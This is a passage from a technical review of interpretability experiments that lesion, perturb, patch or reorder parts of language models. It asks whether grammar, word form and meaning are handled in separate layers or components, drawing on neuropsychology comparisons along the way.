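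SiLU(a) = a / (1 + e^(−a))

This gives −0.27 for a = −1 and −0.03 for a = −5, so two negative pre-activations can produce different outputs. Kong and colleagues wanted to know whether models use that difference.

In every layer, the researchers selected the 1% of neurons whose pre-activations over ordinary text were distributed least like a normal curve. They measured this with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. These neurons tend to give very different values to similar inputs. One of them, in the model Pythia 1.4B, separates "for" from "the". It gives both tokens negative values in eight of the ten pairs it separates most.

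The lesion replaces a with max(a, 0) in the selected neurons, so a pre-activation of −1 gives 0 instead of −0.27, and positive values don't change. For comparison, the researchers did the same to a random 1% of neurons, which changed grammar scores by at most 0.3 percentage points. They also lesioned the neurons whose distributions were closest to normal, using enough of them (40% in Llama) to raise perplexity as much as the original lesion did. Perplexity is e raised to the model's average loss, where the loss is −log p and p is the probability the model gave the actual next token.

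The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points. The last column is the average across eight tests of science knowledge, everyday reasoning, reading comprehension and truthfulness.

| Model | Neurons altered | TSE | BLiMP | Eight other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | selected 1% | −29.2 | −3.7 | −3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | matched control | +1.5 | +0.3 | −10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | selected 1% | −30.0 | −5.4 | −1.0 |
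| Mistral 7B | matched control | +2.6 | −0.5 | −8.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | selected 1% | −6.2 | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | matched control | −2.4 | −1.2 | −1.7 |

Kong and colleagues call this a double dissociation between syntax and other abilities. The evidence is good in Mistral, where the selected neurons matter for grammar and hardly at all for the other abilities. In Llama, TSE accuracy fell to 55.2%, close to guessing, but the lesion lowered scores on the broader BLiMP no more than on the other tests. Llama still shows a crossover, since each damaged version outscores the other on one kind of test. Qwen shows no crossover, because damaging the selected 1% did slightly more harm than the control in all three columns.

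So the lesion spared other abilities in one model and partly spared them in another, but the evidence for the third is weak. The tests also differ in chance accuracy, so a percentage point on one is hard to compare with a percentage point on another. None of them tests word meaning as picture naming does. The loss on ordinary text is better evidence of selectivity. Compared with the matched control, the lesion in Llama raised the loss mostly on determiners, auxiliaries, particles and punctuation, and not on nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs.

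### One group of layers, or every group so far

Kong and colleagues divided Llama's 32 layers into eight groups of four and altered the selected neurons in one group at a time. Altering the early groups had the largest effect on both collections. On BLiMP, it mainly raised errors on ellipsis and subject-verb agreement, with smaller effects on agreement between determiners and nouns ("these dog") and on binding, the rules for what a pronoun or reflexive can refer to. On TSE, altering the first four layers (0–10% depth) raised errors on polarity items by about 20 points. Later groups had much weaker effects.

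In a second series, the researchers altered the first group, then the first two, and so on up to the whole model. Errors grew steadily, especially on ellipsis, both kinds of agreement, and questions and relative clauses in which a phrase stands far from its usual place. Each step kept the earlier damage, so the effect of adding group 6 is the difference between the error rates after damage to groups 1 to 6 and to groups 1 to 5. A high error rate after damage to groups 1 to 6 doesn't by itself show that group 6 is important for grammar.

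The two series together can show whether damage compounds. If damaging group 1 alone adds 10 points of error and damaging group 2 alone adds 4 (invented figures), a total of 14 for both would mean the harms add up. A total of 20 would mean the second lesion does more harm to a model that is already damaged, and a total of 11 would mean the two lesions mostly disrupt the same thing. Kong and colleagues write that small early disruptions compound with depth, but the cumulative curve would rise in all three cases.

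Altering 1% of neurons is also a stronger intervention at some depths than at others. The lesion removes only negative values, so it removes more where neurons rely on those values to distinguish tokens, which in Llama happens most in the earliest layers. The researchers acknowledge this confound in their correlation analysis, and it also affects the comparison of groups.

More seriously, the eight other tests are reported only for damage to the whole model, so this experiment doesn't show whether altering the first four layers spares reading comprehension. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) gives reason to doubt that it does. It tested Falcon-H1, a model that combines attention with state-space components, which carry a running summary of the text forward. Removing these components from the first third of the layers lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad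 multiple-choice exam, from 56.8% to 25.5%, about the level of guessing. Removing them from the last third lowered it only to 53.8%. These lesions are far cruder than Kong's, but they show that early damage can ruin knowledge and reasoning as thoroughly as it ruins grammar. Early damage is not the most harmful for every ability, however. Removing attention from the middle third lowered the same model's score on school mathematics problems to zero, while removing it from the first third left 4%.

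We would therefore expect the early peak in grammar errors whether early layers specialised in grammar or damage there harmed everything.

### Turning a vector or stretching it

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, kept the depth fixed and varied the kind of damage. A vector in the residual stream has a direction and a length, written ‖h‖. One lesion stretches or shrinks the vector without turning it, and the other turns it without changing its length:

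stretched: h' = αh, with α = 1 ± δ/‖h‖

turned: h' = ‖h‖(cos θ · ĥ + sin θ · v̂), with θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²))

Here ĥ is the original direction as a vector of length 1, and v̂ is a random direction at right angles to it. The formulas for α and θ make both lesions move the vector by the same straight-line (L2) distance δ. For a vector of length 20 and δ = 5, the first lesion multiplies the length by 1.25 or 0.75, chosen at random, and the second turns the vector by about 14 degrees.

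The main model was Pythia-410M, a small text model with 24 layers. The researchers disturbed all tokens in each of layers 8 to 15 (35–65% depth) and measured its next-token loss on 281 sentences and its accuracy on 200 agreement pairs from BLiMP. The intact model had a loss of 4.11 and an accuracy of 89.5%.

| Distance δ | Added loss, stretched | Added loss, turned | Agreement, stretched | Agreement, turned |
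|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 3.76 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.26 | 7.06 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.60 | 7.72 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

At δ = 5, turning the vectors lowered the typical probability of the correct next token (the geometric mean) from 1.6% to 0.04%, but barely changed the model's accuracy at choosing between verb forms such as "run" and "runs". Stretching the vectors left the typical probability higher, at about 0.8%, but lowered agreement accuracy by 20 points. Both lesions were in the same eight layers. Since each did more damage than the other on one of the two measures, a difference in overall severity can't explain the result.

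The turned vectors moved further from their intact values in later layers and ended up 124 units away, compared with 39 for the stretched vectors. This helps explain the higher loss after turning, but it makes the good agreement scores more surprising.

Part of the contrast comes from the two measures. Loss depends on the probability of one token among tens of thousands, while agreement depends only on which of two forms is more probable. Random turning may lower the probabilities of "run" and "runs" together, as in the earlier example of a model that can barely continue a sentence but still passes the agreement test. A fairer test would compare two forced choices, one about grammar and one about meaning.

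It is less clear why stretching harms agreement. Pythia rescales each vector to a standard size before the attention and feed-forward parts use it, so stretching hardly changes what the next layer receives. However, stretching a vector by a quarter makes every later update count for a fifth less relative to what was already in the residual stream. Vardhan and Teja propose that length encodes how deep a word is in the sentence's grammatical structure. But the correlation between length and depth is only 0.14, which accounts for 2% of the variation, and a classifier given only the length of middle-layer vectors identified parts of speech barely better than chance.

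They also restored parts of the intact computation in the damaged model. Restoring the attention outputs recovered 28% of the loss caused by turning and 15% of that caused by stretching. Restoring the rescaled vectors recovered 14% of the loss from turning and 30% of that from stretching. This suggests that the lesions spread by partly different routes, but they measured the repairs' effect on loss, so the results don't explain the agreement errors.

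The result may not hold for most current models. The pattern for loss was similar in Pythia-1.4B and OPT-1.3B but reversed in TinyLlama, where small stretches did about five times as much harm as small turns. TinyLlama uses a different rescaling method, the one used in Llama models. The researchers report the agreement test only for Pythia-410M and didn't try other depths.

### What one kind of noise leaves out

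Even so, one counterexample weakens the common inference that a layer handles whatever goes wrong when it is damaged. A laboratory that had only stretched vectors in layers 8 to 15 would have concluded that these layers handle agreement, while one that had only turned them would have concluded that agreement depends on them very little. A map of functions based on one kind of damage therefore shows only how each layer responds to that kind of damage.

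Random noise also affects vectors in a particular way, mostly changing their direction rather than their length. In a space with a thousand or more dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to any given one, so adding random noise of length 5 to a vector of length 20 turns it by 14 degrees but lengthens it by only 3%. If the weight noise in LLaVA reaches the residual stream in roughly this form, the picture-naming experiments mostly tested the effect of turning vectors. Zeroing a matrix removes an update, which shortens the vector if the update pointed the same way as the stream and turns it otherwise. The two methods may therefore give different results for late layers partly because they change the vectors differently.

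Noise of the same size can also have a larger effect at one depth than at another, because it turns short vectors more than long ones. A shift of 5 turns a vector of length 15 by 19 degrees and one of length 25 by 11 degrees, and Pythia's vectors in the disturbed layers range in length from about 15 to 25.

Kong and colleagues found that the method of damage made an even larger difference. Zeroing the negative pre-activations of the selected 2% of neurons doubled perplexity in Llama. Reversing the sign of these neurons' negative outputs instead raised perplexity from 6.5 to 2,277. Sign reversals may also explain some of the harm that noise did to LLaVA.

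### Early function words and late content words

*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026) is the most direct recent test of whether language models handle grammar in early layers and meaning in later ones. It also starts from the lengths of vectors. (Penn had co-written the 2022 critique of the BERT pipeline.) Liu, Srinivasan and Penn call a token a magnet if its vector's direction predicts the lengths of the other tokens' vectors in the same text. For a token u, they fit a straight line to the other vectors' lengths against their cosine similarity with u. The token is a repelling magnet if vectors more similar to u are shorter, and an attracting magnet if they are longer. In the early layers of five models, from BERT to Llama 3.2, the repelling magnets were mostly function words such as "the" and "was".

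The researchers then trained copies of BERT for particular tasks and set the vectors of strong magnets to zero. Removing repelling magnets in early layers lowered accuracy on labelling parts of speech from 91% to below 10%, but largely preserved the model's ability to judge whether a review is positive. Removing attracting magnets in late layers made the model worse at judging reviews, with little effect on labelling parts of speech. As a control, they zeroed the vectors of an equal number of random tokens.

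This is a large double dissociation by depth, but the two lesions also erase different words. The early lesion erases mainly function words, while the late one erases other tokens, including words that carry the sentiment. "The movie was amazing" is still clearly positive without "the" and "was", but without "amazing" it has no sentiment to judge. Erasing random tokens controls for the number of words removed but not for which words they are. Erasing the same words at both depths would show how much of the effect is due to depth.

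*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* reports a dissociation that doesn't depend on location at all. Its authors worked with DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They averaged the vectors of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech to get a direction S for syntax, and the vectors of a sentence's translations into six languages to get a direction for meaning. They then removed one of the two from a sentence's vector X:

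X' = X − (X · S / |S|²) S

Removing the syntax direction reduced a classifier's accuracy at identifying the sequence of parts of speech from 85% to 10%, while the rate at which a sentence's paraphrase was among its three closest matches rose from 85% to 90%. Removing the meaning direction left the classifier's accuracy at 85% but reduced the paraphrase rate to 66%. The procedure removes almost exactly the direction that the classifier needs, which makes the fall to 10% less impressive. But removing a randomly chosen syntax direction left accuracy at 81%, so the effect is specific to the direction removed.

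The figures come from whichever layer scored highest. Similarity in syntax was high throughout the model, while similarity in meaning started low and peaked in the central layers. Grammar and meaning can thus be partly separate within a single layer's vectors, but damaging the whole layer would affect both. The experiment measured only the vectors, not what the model writes after the removal.

### Where the grammar units are

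Other studies use a method from brain imaging to find units that respond to language. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) selected the units that best distinguish sentences from lists of non-words and found that zeroing them impaired language more than zeroing the same number of other units. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects that zeroing pushes a model into unnatural states, and that the method may just have found units with unusually large activations.

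Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, applied the method to grammar in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each BLiMP set, they used half of the pairs to find the 1% of units that respond most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then used the other half to test the effect of damaging those units. Zeroing them lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, against 1.7 for random units. When they replaced the activations with an average value instead, accuracy fell by 7.9 points for the selected units and 5.8 for random ones. The gap between selected and random units shrank from 5.9 points to 2.1, which gives some support to the objection to zeroing. Losses also varied widely between models, from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's 7B model to 20.9 in Gemma.

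Features that respond to grammatical errors can also affect how a model handles correct sentences. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) reports that removing features linked to BLiMP violations usually changed the probability of well-formed sentences too, often by a similar amount.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues' units show a different pattern across depth from Kong's lesions, and *SCALPEL* (Fu, Duan and Cai, 2026) provides a third result. Fu, Duan and Cai trained small changes to the weights of Llama 3.2 1B so that it could no longer tell apart the sentences in a BLiMP set. They penalized changes that were large or disturbed ordinary text, and used the size of the change in each layer to measure that layer's importance. Changes for morphology peaked in the earliest layers, those for syntax came later, and those for meaning were spread across the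 layers. The table is based on the assumption that they followed BLiMP's own labels, which put agreement under morphology, ellipsis under syntax and polarity items under meaning.

| Phenomenon | Kong: most harmful damage | Kryvosheieva: most responsive units | Fu: largest changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | early layers | final layers | earliest layers |
| Ellipsis | early layers | initial layers | later layers |
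| Polarity items | early layers | initial layers | spread out |

The three methods disagree most clearly about grammatical agreement, but they also measure different things. For example, an early layer may help mark "dogs" as plural, and a late one may use that mark to favour "run". The late units would then respond most strongly to "The dogs runs", but damage to the early layer would do the most harm because the late units depend on it. If early layers are fragile, a small change there is enough to remove an ability, so Fu's measure, which is the size of the change, may understate how much the ability depends on those layers.

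## Spelling, word pieces and copying

A model has to recognise the words "dogs" and "run", however the tokenizer has divided them, before it can make the verb agree with the noun. Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. "Hawaii" takes two tokens with a capital H and four without. A text model doesn't process sounds, so for it, word form consists of a word's tokens, their order, and whatever the model has learned about the letters inside them.

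### Joining the pieces of a word

The model processes each token using only that token and earlier ones, so the last token of "northeastern" is the first position where it has access to the whole word. At that position, the model builds a representation of the whole word, a process researchers call detokenization.

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify a token and the tokens before it from that token's vector. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply within the first layers at the last token of a name or a split word, but not at other tokens. The researchers suggest that the model replaces information about the separate pieces with a representation of the whole word or name. This finding rests on linear probes alone, which can overstate such a loss. When the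 researchers used the drop to list the words that each model treats as units, the list covered less than 2% of the split words in the test texts.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, found that a probe at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B distinguished the last tokens of real words from those of shuffled non-words with 89% accuracy. At the second-to-last token, where the word was still incomplete, accuracy was only 61%. They also split single-token words such as "cats" into pieces and compared the last piece's vector with the input vector of every token in the vocabulary. By layer 15, the closest match was the original word in more than 80% of cases. For words with typing errors, the closest match was the correctly spelt word in about 40% of cases.

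Words that the tokenizer always splits have no input vector of their own. Kaplan and colleagues therefore took the last piece's vector from the middle of the model and inserted it into a new prompt for repeating a word. With vectors from layers 5–7, Llama 2 wrote out the complete word in 64% of cases. For 23% of the words, no layer's vector worked. This is better evidence than a probe provides, because it shows that the model itself can use the vector, but it doesn't show that the later layers use it in the same way when the model processes text normally.

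To test that more directly, they took words such as "eating", split into "eat" and "ing", and removed the feed-forward updates that most resembled the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover from the last piece fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random updates made little difference. This result is partly circular, because they used the same comparison with the vocabulary to choose the updates and to measure the loss. A second test avoids this problem by measuring how often Llama 2 names the right capital for a country whose name is split in two. It did so in 88% of cases with no updates removed, 74% with random updates removed, and 41% with the updates resembling the country's name removed. The model evidently needs those updates to connect a split name with facts about the country.

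### Which parts of the early layers do it

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) examined only a model's weights and found structure in GPT-2's first-layer attention that supports joining word pieces. Measuring how well the model joins a particular word requires running it. The most precise interventions come from Busigin and Pinter's *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026). They artificially split words and compared each with its single-token form, using the cosine similarity of the two vectors at layer 30 of Llama 2's 32 layers. "Poor", split into "po" and "or", scored 0.91, while "error", split into "err" and "or", scored 0.48.

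These two words end in the same token, so any difference at that token must come from the first piece. The researchers took one component's output from the successful word, inserted it into the run on the failed word and measured how far the result moved towards "poor":

gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

On average, the failed run started at a similarity of 0.43 to the other word, and the successful run reached 0.95. Replacing the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0) closed 53% of the gap, raising similarity to about 0.71. In ordinary two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same replacement closed only 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure.

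Pairs with the same first token, such as "folder" and "food", gave the opposite result. Replacing layer 1's attention output closed 1% of the gap, while replacing its feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in the first token, and the feed-forward part combines it with the last one.

Busigin and Pinter dispute Kaplan and colleagues' view that the feed-forward part looks up the finished word in a store. When they multiplied its output by factors between 0 and 4, the similarity changed smoothly, without the step they would expect from a lookup. But this only scales a result the feed-forward part has already produced, so the similarity could change smoothly even if the model had found that result by an all-or-nothing lookup. Varying the attention signal the feed-forward part receives would be a better test.

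The two studies also report different depths because they measure different stages. One finds whole words around layers 5–15, and the other finds that most of the work of forming them happens in layers 1 and 2. By layer 2, the last token's vector contains nearly all the information needed to form the right word, but it doesn't yet resemble that word's input vector. Kaplan and colleagues' own attention measurements fit this account, because the last token attended most strongly to the word's earlier tokens in the first two or three layers.

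Busigin and Pinter found that twelve models joined word pieces in the first 6–30% of their layers. This took one to five layers in models whose attention uses a rotary code for the distance between tokens, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position. So the same relative depth can correspond to different stages of processing in different models. Longer words took more layers, but even words split into six tokens needed only the first seven layers of Llama 2. All the words tested also exist as single tokens, so it is still unclear whether rare words and names, which the tokenizer always splits, go through the same steps.

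When a model fails to join the pieces of a word, the result can look like an error of meaning rather than form. After "advanced" was split into "advance" and "d", Llama 2 predicted continuations such as "raft", as if the "d" had begun a new word. If damage to an early layer has the same effect on a question, the model may misinterpret a word and give a fluent, correctly spelt answer to the wrong question. This could account for some of the meaning-level symptoms that Roll and colleagues found after early damage. To estimate how much, researchers could damage the same early layers and compare the model's errors on prompts made entirely of single-token words with its errors on prompts full of split words.

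### Heads that copy tokens and heads that copy meanings

People can copy text by its form or by its meaning. They have to copy random letters one by one, but they can copy a sentence by understanding it and writing it out again. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can also copy in both ways. Earlier work had identified induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. The new study looked for other heads that copy whole words.

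Suppose a prompt contains a series of random tokens followed by "waxwing", which consists of "w", "ax" and "wing". The series then appears again, followed by "w". An intact model can continue with "ax" because it has seen the word before. The researchers replaced the first half of the prompt with other tokens, so that there was nothing to copy. They then restored the output of a single head from the intact run, at the position just before the second "w":

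meaning-copying score = average of [P("ax") with the head restored − P("ax") without it]

The average is over 1,024 names and other subjects. The token right after that position is "w", so a head that makes "ax" more likely must carry information about more than the next token. To find token-copying heads, the researchers used random tokens instead of names and measured the probability of the next token.

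The two scores identified largely different heads. Token-copying heads attended to the next token to be copied, and meaning-copying heads attended to the end of the next word, where the joined representation forms. Single heads had tiny effects. In Llama 2 7B, restoring the strongest meaning-copying head raised the probability of the second token by only 0.11 percentage points, about ten times the effect of the second-strongest. The evidence that these heads matter comes mainly from ablating many of them together.

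For that test, each prompt listed ten words and then a matching list with the last item missing. The second list repeated the words, translated them into English, or gave synonyms or antonyms. The researchers replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with their averages over ordinary text. The results below are for Llama 2 7B.

| Task | Without token-copying heads | Without meaning-copying heads |
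|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | fails | largely unaffected |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | largely unaffected | accuracy falls |
| Copy English words | largely unaffected | largely unaffected |

This is a double dissociation with a crossover, so a difference in severity between the lesions can't explain it. The model could still copy English words after either lesion because either route can copy them, so a test that used only ordinary words would have missed both sets of heads.

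With 32 token-copying heads ablated, about 3% of the total, Llama 2 no longer copied a sentence exactly. It wrote "many times" where the original had "in many cases", and changed the order of the phrases. Llama 3 8B replaced a short Python loop with different code that did the same thing. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, citing a patient who read "canary" as "parrot". The comparison fits the loss of exact form, but the models mostly preserved the meaning, whereas the patient named a different bird. The researchers chose to ablate 32 heads because that was enough to prevent exact copying but not enough to stop the model from copying altogether.

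The separation was less clear in other models. In OLMo 2 7B, ablating meaning-copying heads also harmed the copying of nonsense. In Pythia 6.9B, ablating token-copying heads also harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms. Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, and the researchers suggest that its two routes may not have fully separated. Some of OLMo's meaning-copying heads did start out as token-copying heads. The contrast also weakened in Llama 2 when every word was a single token, perhaps because copying the token is then nearly the same as copying the word.

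In a further experiment, the researchers took the outputs of 80 meaning-copying heads while Llama 2 was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it was translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". A different set of heads carries information about the task. Moving their outputs from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one changed the output language to English and kept the meaning, although this did not work for every pair of languages. Ablating the task heads also ruined translation, so a failed translation alone does not show whether the model has lost the word's meaning or the instruction to translate it.

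### Type of head or depth

Depth explains only a small part of this separation. Meaning-copying heads are concentrated somewhat before the middle of the models, and token-copying heads are more scattered and more often in late layers, but the two sets overlap heavily in depth. In Llama 2, the strongest meaning-copying head is in layer 14 and the third-strongest token-copying head is in layer 11. In OLMo 2, the four strongest meaning-copying heads are in layers 10, 10, 15 and 17, and three of the four strongest token-copying heads are in layers 9, 18 and 21.

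Damaging a whole layer in this range would therefore affect both routes. In copying, different components do different jobs but most layers contain both kinds, an arrangement that was only hypothetical for OLMoE's experts. Token-copying heads are more common near the output, so damage to successive layers might still show a weak shift from losing meaning to losing exact wording. That order agrees with Dell's two steps, but the evidence for separate functions comes from selecting individual heads, and it would largely disappear if the experimenter selected only whole layers.

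### Misspelt input and three maps of the layers

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, damaged the text instead of the model, adding typing errors, scanning errors, stray spaces, swapped capitals, speech-like misspellings and homophones to school mathematics problems. They then measured, in three different senses, which layers were responsible when a model that had solved the clean problem failed on the altered one.

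Sensitivity is how far the alteration moves a layer's average vector:

sensitivity = 1 − cos(h_clean, h_altered)

Causality is the share of failed problems that the model solves after the researchers restore the clean vectors at a given layer. Repair capacity is how much accuracy on altered text improves when the researchers train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, in about five neighbouring layers and keep the rest of the model frozen.

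The sensitivity maps had two shapes. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2 9B, the difference between clean and altered text was large in the first layers and shrank by 21–60% by the last. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, it started small and grew with depth. Restoring clean vectors, however, helped most in the early layers (layers 1–8 in Phi-3.5 and layer 1 in Llama 3). Only these two models in the main comparison met the researchers' condition for trusting the method, which was that restoring the vectors at every layer must rescue at least 80% of the failures.

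In both models, sensitivity and causality were negatively correlated across layers (−0.72 to −0.88), but neighbouring layers are so alike that the researchers estimated only three to five effectively independent observations. The negative correlation makes sense for Llama 3, where one measure rises with depth and the other falls. It is more surprising for Phi-3.5, where both were high near the input, but it could still occur if sensitivity peaked at the very first layer and was low across layers 1–8.

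Clean vectors restored at layer 1 give almost the whole model clean input, while those restored at layer 25 help only the last few layers. Restoring early would therefore have an advantage even if every layer did the same work, so the early peak in causality doesn't mean that the early layers specialise in spelling.

Adapters did worst where one might have expected them to help. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on altered problems for the three models whose results the researchers considered usable. The positions are approximate.

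| Position of adapter | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| Layers 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| Early middle | −5.3 | −7.8 | not tested |
| Middle | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| Late middle | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Last layers | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

Labiosa and colleagues attribute the harm to what they call cascade disruption. Restoring a clean vector gives the exact correction for one problem, whereas an adapter has to learn a general correction and applies it to every input, including text that needs none. All later layers then receive vectors they did not encounter in training. On clean text, the adapted models were identical to the originals up to the adapter and differed from them at every layer after it. The total difference was largest for the earliest adapters, partly because it was summed over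 more layers.

The researchers conclude that adapters did the most damage at the layers implicated by patching, but their figures only partly support this. In Llama 3, the worst position was layers 5–9, which overlaps the range where restoring clean vectors helped, but layer 1, where restoring them helped most, falls in a window that did less harm. In Phi-3.5, the two windows covering layers 1–8 were much less harmful than the middle of the model. Qwen's worst window was one that a different measure, based on the model's weights, had predicted would be the best. If adapters did harm only by disrupting later layers, layers 0–4 should have been the worst position in every model, but they were not the worst in any.

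The harm was also much smaller on multiple-choice questions, where the largest reliable loss was 1.8 points. The researchers suggest this is because a small disturbance accumulates over the many tokens of a worked solution. The study measures correct answers to mathematics problems, so it can't show whether a misspelling in the input leads to errors of form, grammar or meaning in the output. It does show that a layer can look important by one measure and unimportant by another, even when the alteration and the task are the same.

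### Why similar-sounding errors are rare

Damaged LLaVA seldom called a cat a "mat", even though such errors are common in some patients. The most likely explanation lies in how the model chooses a word. The score of each token depends on how well its output vector u matches the final vector h:

z_i = h · u_i

Noise that shifts h by a small amount δ changes each token's score by δ · u_i, where u_i is the token's output vector. Tokens with similar output vectors therefore keep similar scores. Training tends to give similar vectors to words that fit the same contexts, such as "cat" and "dog". "Cat" and "mat" rarely fit the same context, so when "cat" no longer has the highest score, "mat" is not among the tokens with scores close to it.

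In Dell's network, shared sounds can make "mat" a competitor to "cat", and in Hinton and Shallice's reading network, shared letters led to confusions of "cat" with "cot". LLaVA has neither source of error when it names a picture, because its input contains no letters of the target word, and "cat" and "mat" are separate entries in its vocabulary with no parts in common. Heavy noise is more likely to raise the score of an arbitrary word fragment than that of "mat", which produces a non-word.

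This explanation is an inference from how the model works, and no damage experiment described here has tested it directly. When two longer names begin with the same token, a model that has already written that token could continue with the wrong ending. If the explanation is right, real-word errors of form should be more common among names that share a first token than among equally similar names that don't.

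### What text models learn about sound

Text models do encode some information about pronunciation. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, trained a linear probe to identify the speech sounds in a word from its input vector in Llama 3.2 1B. The probe was right for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% for a probe trained on random vectors.

They also intervened. The probe gave them a direction for each vowel, so they could subtract one vowel from a word's vector and add another:

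E' = E + c(v_new − v_old)

As c increased, the model's rhymes for "leet" tended to change from words with an "ee" sound to words with a short "e", so the model uses this information when it rhymes. One attention head in layer 12 of 16 affected the choice of rhyme by far the most. When the researchers silenced it together with two similar heads in layer 14, the model stopped giving rhymes as single tokens and spelt them out in pieces, such as "l" and "ush" for "plush", though not all of these were real rhymes. Restoring any one of the three heads brought back normal behaviour, so they can evidently replace one another.

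These heads are at 80% and 93% depth. Roll and colleagues, whose models included the same small Llama, found hardly any symptoms after damage beyond 70% depth. But their tests didn't include rhyming, so they could easily have missed a function that only rhyming requires.

Models' knowledge of how words sound is also incomplete. In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) probed six models for rhyme, pronunciation and number of syllables. They left out rhymes that share their last three letters, to stop the probes from relying on spelling. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on rhymes was 72.5% at the input, 79.8% at 20% depth and 74.9% at the end, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the best results came from 20–60% depth. When they put slashes between the letters, which forced the model to process them one at a time, accuracy at 20%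 depth rose to 85.1%. Whole-word tokens apparently leave out some of the information about sound that separate letters would provide.

All of these results come from probing, and the pronunciation scores are particularly hard to interpret. The researchers numbered the speech sounds from 1 to 39 and had the probe predict the numbers, as if sound 12 were closer to 13 than to 30. A low score may reflect this arbitrary order as much as a lack of knowledge in the model. The results still broadly agree with *P-CoT* (2025), which describes text models as having absorbed patterns of sound but often failing at explicit tasks such as rhyming and counting syllables.

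A model can therefore select words by sound when the prompt asks for a rhyme and supplies a word to start from. A picture-naming task has no such request or starting word, so the same knowledge may not affect the choice between "cat" and "mat". "No index of words by sound" is too strong a description of text models in general, but it may be accurate for naming. Damaging one model in the same way during both tasks would test this. If the model uses sound only when the task calls for it, the damaged model should produce many near-rhymes when asked for rhymes but still hardly ever call a cat a "mat".

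## Removing, repeating and reordering whole layers

Researchers have removed layers from many text models or run the layers in a different order, often to find out how much smaller the models could be. Most models keep working after either change to their middle layers, but how well they work depends heavily on the test. If a model worked out word form, grammar and meaning in separate layers, one after another, either change to those layers should make it fail.

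### Ways to rearrange a stack

The table shows the main operations on a model with eight layers.

| Operation | Order of layers | What it would suggest if the model still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | |
| Skip layer 5 | 1 2 3 4 6 7 8 | The model can do without layer 5, and layer 6 can use layer 4's output |
| Swap layers 5 and 6 | 1 2 3 4 6 5 7 8 | Neither layer needs the other to run first |
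| Reverse the middle | 1 2 6 5 4 3 7 8 | The order of the middle layers hardly matters |
| Run the middle in parallel | 1 2 (3, 4, 5 and 6 side by side) 7 8 | The middle layers don't build on one another |
| Repeat a central layer | 1 2 4 4 4 4 7 8 | The middle layers all do the same work |

Let h be the vector that leaves layer 4, and let f5 and f6 be the updates that layers 5 and 6 compute. After both layers, the residual stream contains

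intact: h + f5(h) + f6(h + f5(h))

swapped: h + f6(h) + f5(h + f6(h))

layer 5 skipped: h + f6(h)

The first two results are equal if neither update changes when the other is already in the stream. A harmless swap therefore suggests that the two layers work independently, though they may still do different work. A harmless skip is harder to interpret because layer 5's update may be small, later layers may compensate for its loss, or the test may not depend on it.

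### Removing or swapping single layers

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes an early test that deleted transformer layers one at a time. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers and also swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They then compared the altered models' predictions on ordinary text with those of the intact models. The altered models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions, but this range can't include changes to the first layer, because deleting or moving it ruined every model's predictions. Without the first layer, the models spread their probability over many tokens instead of settling on one wrong token. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some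 models, though the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. In the middle of the models, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one.

Lad and colleagues found that swapping a pair of layers did the most harm at the ends of the models, with no comparable peak in between. A sharp boundary between modules might have produced such a peak. If grammar ended at layer 12 and meaning began at layer 13, swapping those two layers should do more harm than swapping two layers within either module. The test is not very sensitive, however, because swapping one pair leaves all the other layers of both modules in order.

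### Four proposed stages

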